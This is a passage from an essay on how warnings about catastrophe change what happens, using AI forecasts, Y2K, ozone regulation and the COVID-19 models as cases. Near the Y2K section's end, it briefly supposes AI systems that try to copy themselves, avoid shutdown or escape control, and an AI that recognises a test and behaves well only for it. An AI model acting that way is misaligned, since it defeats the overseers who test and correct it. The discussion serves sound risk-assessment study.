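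Dupuy would reply that ε is not an ordinary chance, because projected time does not branch into alternative futures. But he and Grinbaum also hold that a public description of the future is acceptable only if it is a fixed point, meaning that it still comes true after people react to it. A prophecy of certain doom does not meet this condition if people react by averting the doom.

Shores (2022), in *Diabolical Diagramming*, reconstructs a further step by which Dupuy tries to remove the contradiction. Dupuy lets the truth of a statement about what must happen depend on when someone makes it. "By 2040 the catastrophe will necessarily have happened" can be true in 2026 and false in 2040 if no catastrophe has happened by then. This is consistent, but the same reasoning could defend any failed prediction. A racing tipster whose horse lost on Saturday could say that on Friday it was true that the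 horse had to win. Shores also asks what believers should do when the date passes safely, and why people who accept a fixed future shouldn't simply settle on a safe one.

According to Shores, Dupuy requires a theory of time to be consistent and useful but doesn't require it to be true, and he compares the choice to a physicist's choice of geometry. The comparison doesn't help him much, because a physicist can know that a geometry is a convention and still use it. A fated catastrophe has to frighten people, and those who know they adopted the belief for its usefulness have less reason to be frightened.

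One version of this argument does make sense without a new theory of time. In *The War That Must Not Occur*, Dupuy says that nuclear war is necessary but that people may be able to postpone it forever. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent every year and never falls. War is then certain to come eventually, after an average wait of 100 years. If people cut the yearly risk to a constant 0.1 percent, war is still certain, but the average wait is 1,000 years. In this case it is literally true that war will happen and that people can delay it, which gives them a good reason to act.

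Catastrophe is almost certain to happen eventually only if the yearly risk stays above some minimum. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total over all future years is less than 2 percent, and the catastrophe will probably never happen. AI could follow either pattern. The danger may shrink quickly if researchers find a dependable way to control very capable systems, but it may not if every new generation of systems brings a fresh chance of disaster.

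Dupuy's parable also works better as a warning than as a prophecy. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy takes it from the German philosopher Günther Anders. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously, so he dresses in mourning and tells a crowd that they are the dead, killed by tomorrow's flood. That evening a carpenter offers to help build the ark, "so that it may become false". The carpenter evidently thinks the deaths are avoidable, so Noah has made a possible disaster vivid to him without convincing him that it is fated.

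### Why a flat prediction may persuade better than a warning

The philosopher Stefan Schubert has a simpler reason for thinking that predictions may move people more than warnings do. The warning "If nothing is done, there will be a disaster" describes a situation that everyone knows will not arise, because people nearly always do something. Readers can accept it completely and still conclude that it doesn't concern the actual future. They can't dismiss a prediction for that reason if it puts the probability of disaster high even after accounting for the efforts people are expected to make.

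Schubert uses the term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. He suggests that some predictions that look too gloomy may have been meant as warnings. He doesn't conclude that people should relax, because an optimistic prediction can also defeat itself.

His point supports an honest all-things-considered forecast at least as well as it supports a prophecy of doom. It counts against a conditional forecast only when nobody expects the condition to hold. A forecast of "an 18 percent risk if present efforts continue" is still informative, because present efforts may well continue, and a reader can't assume that someone else's extra effort is already on the way.

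### What AI writers have claimed

Kokotajlo and colleagues disclaim any such strategy in *AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario of 2025. They give predictive accuracy as their goal and describe the scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a footnote, they write that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but that they are emphatically not doing this and hope the events they depict never happen. They say they wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming at a particular ending.

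AI 2027 is meant to influence events by starting a conversation about how to steer towards a good future. Its two endings make that easier because they show readers that the outcome depends partly on a choice. In the scenario, AI surpasses all humans at all tasks over the course of 2027. According to the text that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, this was roughly the writers' median guess, but they thought it could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster.

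The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about AI for many years, published a response, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, that praises the scenario but calls the race ending the only realistic path. MIRI says the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI titled their 2025 book about superintelligent AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are close to certain that everyone would die if it were built, but the conditional title leaves open whether anyone will build it. Their claim is therefore a warning, not a fated catastrophe of Dupuy's kind. Schubert's complaint doesn't apply to it either, since companies are openly trying to build superintelligent AI.

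Readers easily overlook the "if". El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, summarises both works as asserting that superintelligent AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade. This summary omits the condition in one and the slowdown in the other. Nothing in either work shows that its writers state a higher risk than they believe.

A conditional prediction can turn out to be false. In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow said that nuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their weapons. They built more weapons instead, and no nuclear war occurred. Snow's claim was false as stated, and no one can defend it by saying that people heeded him. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is harder to test, because the only way to refute it is to build superintelligence and survive.

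### Honesty and credibility

Jonas openly considered the objection that a deliberately exaggerated prophecy is a lie. He thought a "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good, might become necessary if the truth proved too hard to bear, but he hoped the "grim truth" could inspire people instead. In Dinneen's reading, even these passages were meant to frighten people with the prospect of deception and tyranny, so that they would restrain themselves while they still had a choice. This reading is generous, since Jonas wanted restraint "freely if possible, compelled if necessary".

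Exaggeration is needed less often than it seems. The government with the 10 percent threshold would also have acted on an honest estimate of the risk if it did nothing. Exaggerating changes the government's decision only when the honest estimate is below the threshold, so that the government would decline to act if it knew the truth. Someone who would lie to save one life may see no reason not to exaggerate to save billions, but in this case they would be overruling the government, perhaps without knowing the downsides of the action.

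Exaggerating a risk also affects whether people heed the next warning. Suppose the true risk of catastrophe is 8 percent without action and 1 percent with it. A forecaster publishes 12 percent, which gets the government to act and lowers the risk by 7 percentage points. Later a second danger appears, with a risk of 40 percent without action and 5 percent with it. The government would have had an 80 percent chance of heeding an honest warning, but that chance is only 40 percent because it has discovered the earlier exaggeration. This adds 14 percentage points of risk. In this example, exaggerating reduces overall risk only if the chance of being found out and then facing such a danger is below one half. Forecasters who expect the decisive moment within a few years may accept that risk, but they will probably have to raise the alarm more than once before then.

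Evidence from weather warnings suggests that false alarms do some harm. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that expected deaths from a tornado were 12 to 29 percent higher in areas where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. The study was observational, and the areas may have differed in other ways. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to treat a town's roads against ice, using advice with different false-alarm rates. Both very high and very low rates led to worse decisions, and a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast improved both the decisions and people's willingness to follow the advice. This favours publishing honest probabilities, at least where people face the same choice repeatedly.

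People also start out trusting forecasters of AI catastrophe less than they trust weather services. Some scoring rules would reward these forecasters for overstating the risk, and The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that AI companies profit from sounding alarmed.

### Fear, fatalism and attention

Frightening messages usually work, though modestly. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. The paper found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. The messages worked better when they told people they could do something effective about the danger. This fits Fleming's observation and is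 a problem for any prophecy that presents the disaster as fated.

A larger study found that fear can make people talk more about climate change without making them do more about it. *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Messages designed to provoke negative emotions raised people's willingness to share climate information by 12.1 percent, more than any other kind. But when participants could do a tedious task to have trees planted, none of the 11 messages made them do more of it, and several made them do less.

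Dupuy denies that his view is fatalistic, arguing that people who believe in the catastrophe can keep postponing it. Shores doubts that this would motivate them. Projected time requires nearly everyone to accept the same dreaded future, including those who profit from the present course, and people who see how unlikely that is may give up. Something similar may have been happening among those who warn about AI. Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, described them as moving towards "a sort of fatalism" and quoted Soares as saying "We've run out of time" to put adequate technical safeguards in place. But Soares was giving up on technical safeguards, and his book's title suggests another remedy, which is not to build dangerous AI.

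None of these experiments compared a flat prediction with a warning about the same danger, so they don't settle whether Schubert is right. A direct test would give one group a high probability of disaster that takes society's expected response into account, give another group the probability of disaster if nothing is done, and measure what each group did.

Critics also object that predictions of extinction distract from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which already worried them more than catastrophe did.

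That is good evidence about what people worry about after reading a headline, but money and parliamentary time are limited in a way that worry isn't. A legislature that spends its session on extinction may have no time left for fraud or discrimination. Efforts to prevent extinction can also go to the wrong remedy. "Everyone will die" makes every measure against it seem justified, however drastic, and a government can't tell from it whether inspections, safety research or a moratorium would lower the risk most.

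## Y2K and how to judge a warning that was heeded

In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing or replacing computers that might fail on 1 January 2000. The date passed with only minor trouble, and people still disagree about whether the spending prevented a disaster. Any AI warning that people heed could lead to the same disagreement.

### The fault and the forecasts

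Early programmers saved storage, then expensive, by writing years with two digits, so that 1998 became 98. A computer that used such dates could mistake the year 2000 for 1900, a problem known as the millennium bug, or Y2K. In *The Millennium Bug* (1999), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson describes how it threatened a bank where he worked in 1986. The bank's new accounting software would have failed in stages, starting with 180-day deposits 180 days before the millennium and ending with ordinary current accounts. His manager warned the bank, which refused to change its plans and later spent a fortune on repairs.

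Many people were more afraid of faults in embedded systems, the chips that control equipment such as lifts, switchgear and medical devices. If enough of these chips failed at once, power cuts, telephone failures and bank closures might make one another worse. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Martyn Thomas (2017) recalls fears that bank records would disappear, wiping out both savings and debts.

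Expert forecasts varied widely. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's committee on the problem, as saying in June 1998 that he didn't know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession. A month later Anderson told Cambridge University that there was perhaps a 5 percent chance of serious national disruption, such as a power failure lasting more than two days. He put the chance of no measurable economic damage at 20 percent.

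John Koskinen, the US government's chief spokesman on Y2K, forecast both what would happen without further repairs and what he actually expected to happen. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) quotes him as saying that, if people had done no more than they had by early 1998, "the world as we knew it would end". People who remember Y2K as a failed official prediction of collapse forget that condition. In November 1999, with most of the important repairs finished, Koskinen told Congress that the main US power, telephone, financial and transport networks "will make a successful transition", according to *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (International Information Programs, 1999). *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a Commerce Department report, likewise forecast only a brief effect on growth, mainly because firms had known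 about the problem for years and had good reasons to fix it.

### The repairs and what still failed

Programmers searched millions of lines of code for dates and rewrote them. Some kept two-digit years and added a rule, for instance that 00 to 29 meant 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 meant 1930 to 1999. The GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reported in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) that 21 percent of the federal government's most important systems were ready in May 1997 and 99.9 percent in December 1999.

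*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts the cost in the United States at about $100 billion, or about $365 per resident. The federal government spent $8.5 billion of that. Worldwide figures are much rougher. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) gives $200 billion for private organisations, while the Senate committee cites estimates of $320 billion and $500 billion, the higher one from a magazine journalist.

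Hundreds of faults still appeared, but the Senate committee found that none had caused serious disruption. A ground station for US spy satellites couldn't process their data and took until 3 January to recover fully. A system that warns pilots of dangerous winds failed at eight sites for about two hours, and GAO thought the failure could have affected flights in severe weather. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. The response caused some of the trouble. An emergency telephone system in Charlotte, North Carolina, broke down during Y2K tests, and at least one bank ran out of cash and had to close for a day.

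One Y2K fault in England did lasting harm. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that a Sheffield hospital's software gave about 150 women wrong results, and nobody noticed for four months. Four women told they were at low risk gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others belatedly decided to have abortions.

The true number of faults is certainly higher than the official count. On an international reporting website, 32 countries listed no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. Bennett told the Senate that people abroad had kept quiet out of embarrassment, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. But a fault that someone could fix quietly was not a catastrophe, so the missing reports are little evidence of whether Y2K repairs averted one.

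### The case that the repairs averted serious failures

The best evidence that the repairs were needed is the number of faults found before the deadline. In surveys, more than 70 percent of companies said they had already experienced Y2K faults, nearly all of them unknown to the public. At Cambridge, some scanners and other major equipment would have failed without new software from their makers. In a reply to a blog post by Quiggin, a software engineer who had worked on laboratory systems in Australia recalled finding faults that would have affected a company testing samples from millions of patients. Many samples were perishable and some tests were urgent, so even a short failure could have done harm.

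The faults that still occurred also support this case, because they show what unrepaired software did. By mid-February 2000, companies processing claims for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. An official traced most of them to doctors and other providers who hadn't upgraded their systems. Shops that hadn't installed a free upgrade to one payment program charged customers twice. Shops that used the same program with the upgrade avoided the fault, which makes this close to a controlled experiment.

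These failures were small, though, and technicians fixed most of them quickly. Defenders of the repairs can reply that the fixes were quick because nearly everything else was working. If thousands of banks, hospitals and suppliers had failed in the same week, each would have waited longer for help. Thomas, writing in the Gulf Times, says the work prevented tens of thousands of failures, but concedes that some suppliers sold customers upgrades they didn't need.

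### The case that much of the money was wasted

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, argues that most organisations should have waited for faults to appear and then repaired them, a policy called "fix on failure". He makes an exception for critical systems that must work continuously. His main evidence comes from those who prepared least. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only its critical systems, yet it had no evident computer failures. Schools and small firms that had done little reopened in January with few problems. A US government report attributed the lack of complaints from small businesses partly to firms' tendency not to report problems they fix quickly. Quiggin points out that fix on failure had therefore worked for those firms.

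He also argues that 1999 had already provided a test. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their software was already handling the new dates. A consulting firm had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical system failing in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. The argument is weaker for organisations that had finished their repairs before the test, but some organisations that passed were poorly prepared.

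Anderson's inspection of Cambridge University is better evidence, because he asked directly what would have happened without repairs. The university has more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, whose work ranges from treating patients to running particle accelerators. None of the faults found would have seriously affected that work, even if everyone had ignored them until January. If an electronic door lock failed, for example, someone could fit an ordinary metal one in half an hour. Anderson published this on 11 December 1999, before anyone knew the outcome. He concluded that the average small business owner who had done nothing had probably acted rationally, though he still thought a large bank might fail.

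Tests of embedded chips also weaken the case that there was a disaster to avert. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 percent of the chips would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 implied a rate of 0.001 percent, 2,000 to 3,000 times lower. Repairs probably can't explain such a large drop, so the original fear was mostly mistaken.

### Whether the late starters were really unprepared

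According to the official reports, the countries that seemed to have done nothing had benefited from other people's work. In 1996, repairs to business software on large computers cost $1 to $2 per line of code. Experts expected that to pass $4 by 1998, but automated tools cut it to a few cents. Late starters could also use other countries' test results to skip equipment that had proved harmless. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies repaired their foreign sites and pushed their host countries to prepare. Some organisations turned their computers' clocks back or switched to manual work over the New Year.

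The International Y2K Cooperation Center also argues that spending roughly matched each country's dependence on computers, but that dependence leaves much of the variation in its own figures unexplained. Even after it adjusted for the number of automated systems, its spending index ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria.

Quiggin answers that computers were widely used in Italy too, and that countries with older software should have suffered more, because the oldest programs were the most likely to contain the fault. He also asks why Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, didn't copy the late starters. That is a fair question for Australia but not for the United States, because someone had to do the early tests before others could copy the results. Even in Australia's case, officials in 1997 had no reason to expect that the price of repairs would collapse.

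Even if the evidence was "clearly decisive by mid-1999", as Quiggin says, it came too late to save most of the money. The US was spending about $30 billion a year, so by then only about $15 billion of the $100 billion was still unspent.

Repairing large payment, payroll and hospital systems was probably worthwhile, but much of the checking of small firms and ordinary devices probably was not. No government measured the costs and benefits thoroughly enough to show how much of the money was well spent. Quiggin wrote in *Y2K*, a blog post published 25 years after the event, that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

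### What a quiet New Year can prove

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither. Kopec shows that forecasters must calculate both probabilities given that the prediction was public, because publication can change them.

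He imagines three voters, A, B and C, who each toss a coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst hypothesizes that A will vote for X and so predicts that X will win. If the analyst keeps quiet, X has a 3/4 chance of winning with A's vote and a 1/4 chance without it, so a win for X supports the hypothesis with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the analyst announces the prediction and B responds by voting for X, then X is certain to win with A's vote and has an even chance without it, so the ratio falls to 2.

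Suppose instead that the announcement makes A vote first and tell the others. If A chooses X, B and C still toss their coins, but if A chooses Y, B and C both vote for X. X's chance of winning is then 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1 if it is false. So if X wins, as the analyst predicted, the win is evidence *against* the hypothesis behind the prediction.

Let H be the hypothesis that systems left unrepaired for Y2K would have failed badly. A quiet New Year is certain if H is false, but if H is true, its probability depends on how much people repaired. The probabilities below are illustrative, and the last column shows how probable H should seem after a quiet New Year to someone who started at 50 percent.

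| Preparation | Chance of a quiet New Year if H is true | Chance if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief in H after a quiet New Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough repairs | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 47% |
| Late or partial repairs | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 38% |
| No repairs | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |

A quiet New Year nearly refutes H if the country made no repairs, but it is almost no evidence either way if the repairs were thorough. Quiggin therefore looks to Italy and the small firms, and his critics try to show that Italy was not really unprepared. If they are right, Italy belongs in the middle row and its experience is only modest evidence against H.

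Quiggin could reply that many countries were in Italy's position. If ten of them each had an independent 0.6 chance of a quiet New Year under H, all ten would stay quiet only 0.6 percent of the time. But the chances weren't independent, because the same cheap tools and shared test results protected all of them. Evidence from small firms has a different weakness. Most of them really had done little, but we can't infer much about a bank from a shop that, unlike the bank, can write its bills by hand for a week.

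### Two mistakes about heeded warnings

The *preparedness paradox* is the tendency to conclude, when preparation averts a disaster, that there was never any danger. Someone who makes this mistake about a well-prepared country reads the top row of the table as if it were the bottom row, and lowers their estimate from 50 percent to 9 percent when the evidence justifies lowering it only to 47 percent. Thomas writes that people who worked nights and weekends to meet the deadline are angry when others infer from their success that the threat wasn't serious.

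The opposite mistake is to credit every quiet outcome to the warning. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* reports that supporters of the repairs cited the lack of breakdowns as evidence that the money was well spent. But a quiet New Year was certain if the danger was imaginary and slightly less than certain if it was real, so it can't be evidence that the danger was real, however thorough the repairs were. Supporters need other evidence, such as the faults programmers found in testing.

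Officials had little reason to guard against the second mistake. Quiggin explains that someone who advised waiting would gain little from being right and might be blamed, or even sued, if a system failed, while someone who advised repairing everything could always credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. He recommends officially assigning someone to argue against the consensus, and evaluating prevention programmes properly afterwards.

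Critics of AI warnings go further and say that a heeded warning can't be falsified at all. They are nearly right if they mean the final outcome can't refute it. The outcome could still have confirmed the Y2K warning, because widespread collapse despite the repairs would have proved the danger was real. But the warning also depended on smaller claims that people could check in advance, and some were false. The projected failure rate for chips was far too high. Y2K pundits had also expected widespread failures on 1 January and 9 September 1999, but both dates passed, in Anderson's words, "without even a ripple".

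### Checking AI warnings before the outcome

We can't test warnings of human extinction by comparing people who prepared with people who didn't, because if one company ignores the warnings and builds an AI that escapes control, people in the most careful countries die too. If the company ignores them and nothing happens, its systems may not yet be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Scientists can sometimes use a model to calculate what would have happened without a response, but no model of AI catastrophe is reliable enough for that. Comparisons are possible for smaller harms, such as cyberattacks, because some countries and companies will have weaker safeguards than others. However, those with weaker safeguards may borrow their neighbours', as the late starters did with Y2K.

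Even if nobody heeded the warnings, humanity's survival would provide little evidence about the most common estimates. Suppose that, if nobody responds, one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 0.1 percent. If humanity then survives the decade, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.999, or about 0.9, so its survival is as weak a piece of evidence as a quiet New Year after thorough Y2K repairs.

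Tests made before the outcome can provide much more evidence than ten safe years. The closest equivalent to Anderson's inspection would be to remove an AI system's safeguards in a sealed test environment and measure how often it tries to copy itself or avoid shutdown. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of seeing frequent attempts is 80 percent if AI without safeguards is very dangerous and 30 percent if it isn't. Someone who initially put the probability of that danger at 50 percent should raise it to 73 percent if the attempts are frequent and lower it to 22 percent if they are rare.

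Such a test would be harder to interpret than a test of a chip, because an advanced AI, unlike a chip, might recognise the test and behave well only for that reason. Developers who know the test in advance may also train their systems to pass it without making them any safer, so testers should keep some tests secret. People will also disagree about the 0.8 and the 0.3. The 2023 study of opposing forecasters suggests that results like these would do little to bring the two sides together.

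Forecasters can also make predictions that, unlike most conditional forecasts of catastrophe, will be settled within a few years. They can predict when AI will reach a stated level of ability, whether dangerous behaviour will become more common as systems improve, and how often human overseers will catch faults that testers have planted. These predictions are most useful if forecasters say in advance which results would lower their estimated probability of catastrophe and by how much. Forecasters would also have to publicise reassuring results as widely as the original warning, which may be difficult. Anderson's warnings about Y2K in 1997 and 1998 received massive coverage, but journalists thought his reassuring findings were boring.

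## Ozone, COVID-19 and what past responses imply for AI

We can't observe what would have happened without the Y2K repairs, but scientists have simulated what would have happened to the ozone layer if the chemicals that destroy it had never been regulated. A similar calculation for COVID-19 was less useful, because the spread of a virus depends on how people behave, and people change their behavior when they are frightened. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are more like the COVID-19 calculation than the ozone one.

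### From a 1974 prediction to a treaty

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet (UV) radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy some of this ozone. CFCs are stable enough to drift intact into the stratosphere, where UV radiation breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A single chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules because it comes out of each reaction unchanged.

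Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, and CFC manufacturers disputed the theory. American shoppers began avoiding aerosol sprays anyway, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. World CFC production dipped, then rose again as other uses grew. In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, which IISD's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) describes as the first step in protecting the ozone layer. The convention committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts in CFCs.

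Two months later, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) write in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* that the threat had proved "far worse than forecast". Molina and Rowland were right about the cause, but the earlier forecasts had considered only reactions between gases. Over Antarctica, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Chlorine destroys ozone much faster when it can react on the cloud particles, according to NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency.

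Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 13 years after the prediction. It first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Delegates signed before the evidence was complete, while research flights were still investigating the cause of the Antarctic hole. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 replaced the halving with a ban and moved the deadline for those countries up to 1996. The treaty later covered the first replacements for CFCs, which also damage ozone, and from 2016 a second set, which do not harm ozone but warm the climate. Every country eventually joined, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, puts the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5 percent.

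### The world without the treaty

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a future in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3 percent a year. Their model linked chemistry, radiation and winds, so losing ozone could cool the stratosphere, change its circulation and cause further losses. The simulated world had lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, when summer sunlight in Washington, D.C., could burn skin in about five minutes.

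Some of the damage came suddenly. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years, once the air was cold enough for the reactions that now cause the Antarctic hole. Tropical measurements taken in 2050 would have given little cause for alarm.

Paul Young and colleagues (2021) extended the simulation to plants. The UN panel review *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion* summarises their results. In the simulation, biologically harmful UV radiation rose by about 400 percent over the century, and the damage left 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon in plants. That carbon stayed in the air as an extra 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which warmed the planet by a further 0.5 to 1.0 °C. The review describes these estimates as very uncertain. *Environmental consequences of interacting effects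 of changes in stratospheric ozone* describes later simulations in which global rainfall also shifted, with more in India and the Sahel and less in southern Europe.

Scientists can check much of this even though the disaster never happened. The treaty changed how much chlorine reached the stratosphere but not how chlorine reacts with ozone, which chemists can measure in a laboratory. Scientists can therefore run a model with the real emissions and compare its results with real ozone measurements. If the two match, there is good reason to trust the model's results for higher emissions. Nobody could check Y2K forecasts this way, because no common law governed how thousands of different programs would fail.

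*Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* comes closest to a controlled comparison. It combines the actual weather of past years with the chlorine levels expected without the treaty, and finds that the Antarctic hole would have been about 40 percent larger by 2013. Using the actual weather matters because the size of the hole varies so much from year to year. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, and at its worst was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010, according to the UN's weather agency (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The treaty could have looked like a success in 2025 and a failure in 2026, but the main difference between the two years was an unusually strong polar vortex in 2026. It is more useful to compare a year's hole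 with the one that would have formed that same year at higher chlorine levels. Paul Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine had stayed at its 2000 peak, NOAA reports.

The assumption of 3 percent growth a year, however, doesn't follow from chemistry. At that rate, production in 2065 would be ten times what it was in 1987. People would surely have acted long before they were getting sunburned in five minutes, and the discovery of the ozone hole would probably have led to some national bans even if the Montreal talks had collapsed. The simulation therefore shows the combined effect of the treaty and every other reaction, which is larger than the effect of the treaty alone. The study that stops at 2013 depends much less on this assumption.

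The forecast of ozone recovery also depends on policy. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment by WMO and the UN Environment Programme projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, "if current policies remain in place". But the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that these emissions are delaying recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the possible delay, including the effect of space debris, at up to a decade. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according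 to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

### COVID-19 and the forecast of 510,000 deaths

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published Report 9, which estimated that an uncontrolled epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain. The figure assumed that the government imposed no controls and that people didn't change their behaviour on their own, which the team called unlikely. A week later the prime minister told people to stay at home. The United Kingdom recorded well over 150,000 COVID-19 deaths in the next two years, far fewer than 510,000. The lower toll can't refute the forecast, though many people thought it did, because the forecast was for an epidemic without controls or changes in behaviour, and that never happened.

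The forecast may also have helped to prevent what it described. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) argue that the Imperial model may have influenced scientific advice, government policy and individuals' choices. Its effect is hard to isolate because reports of overwhelmed Italian hospitals reached Britain in the same weeks, and nobody can observe a Britain that saw those reports but not the model.

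The 510,000 figure assumes no policy, so the forecast's influence on advice and policy doesn't invalidate it. But if people stay home because they have read about 510,000 deaths, fewer will die even if the government does nothing, so publishing the forecast undermines its assumption that people won't change their behaviour.

van Basshuysen and colleagues conclude that such influence can make a model worse at predicting an epidemic, but that changing the epidemic's course can be a success of a different kind. The second conclusion needs a qualification. A badly mistaken model can also change an epidemic's course, for example by frightening people away from hospitals they need. To call the influence a success, we have to know that the danger was real and that the response did more good than harm, and the influence itself is no evidence of either.

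### Why "no action" is a poor baseline for an epidemic

Ferguson's team assumed in its main calculation that each infected person would initially infect 2.4 others. If we ignore immunity, the epidemic stops growing when each infects only one, which requires people to cut their risky contacts by 1 − 1/2.4, or about 58 percent. If people do this voluntarily once deaths reach 500 a day, deaths will hover around that level, because people will relax when the number falls and become cautious again when it rises. If people respond only at 1,000 deaths a day, deaths will hover around 1,000. Without government action, the outcome therefore depends heavily on how many deaths people will tolerate, which can't be measured in a laboratory.

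Even the 2.4 isn't a fixed property of the virus, whereas a chlorine atom reacts with ozone the same way whatever people believe about it. Nautilus' *What's Missing in Pandemic Models* explains that the same pathogen can spread differently, and kill a different share of those it infects, depending on the population and setting.

"No action" can therefore mean either that nobody reacts or only that the government imposes no new rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country would suffer 500,000 deaths if nobody reacted, 200,000 if people protected themselves without new rules, and 100,000 under a lockdown. A government that compares the lockdown with the first figure will think it saves 400,000 lives, when it really saves 100,000. The middle case is the realistic one. In the spring of 2020, for example, Sweden kept most shops, restaurants and schools for younger children open, and people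 there still travelled and met less.

The comparison should also cover deaths from all causes. An unchecked epidemic can fill the hospitals that other patients need, while restrictions can deprive people of income and routine medical care, as Nautilus points out.

Modellers who include behaviour can overestimate or underestimate its effect. At the University of Illinois, Nigel Goldenfeld and Sergei Maslov built models that helped persuade the university to close its campus in early 2020. Their new model for the reopening allowed for students studying, eating and partying together, and for how well testing and isolation would work, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2021). They did not expect some students to go to parties after testing positive, and cases soon exceeded the forecast.

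AI forecasts have the same ambiguity. A forecast that assumes "no new law is passed" still allows for companies holding back a dangerous system because they fear lawsuits, lost customers or their own engineers' resignations, while one that assumes "nobody responds" excludes all of that. AI forecasters also have no equivalent to the part of the ozone calculation that didn't depend on people, because no established science describes how an advanced AI would escape human control.

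### How often people act in time

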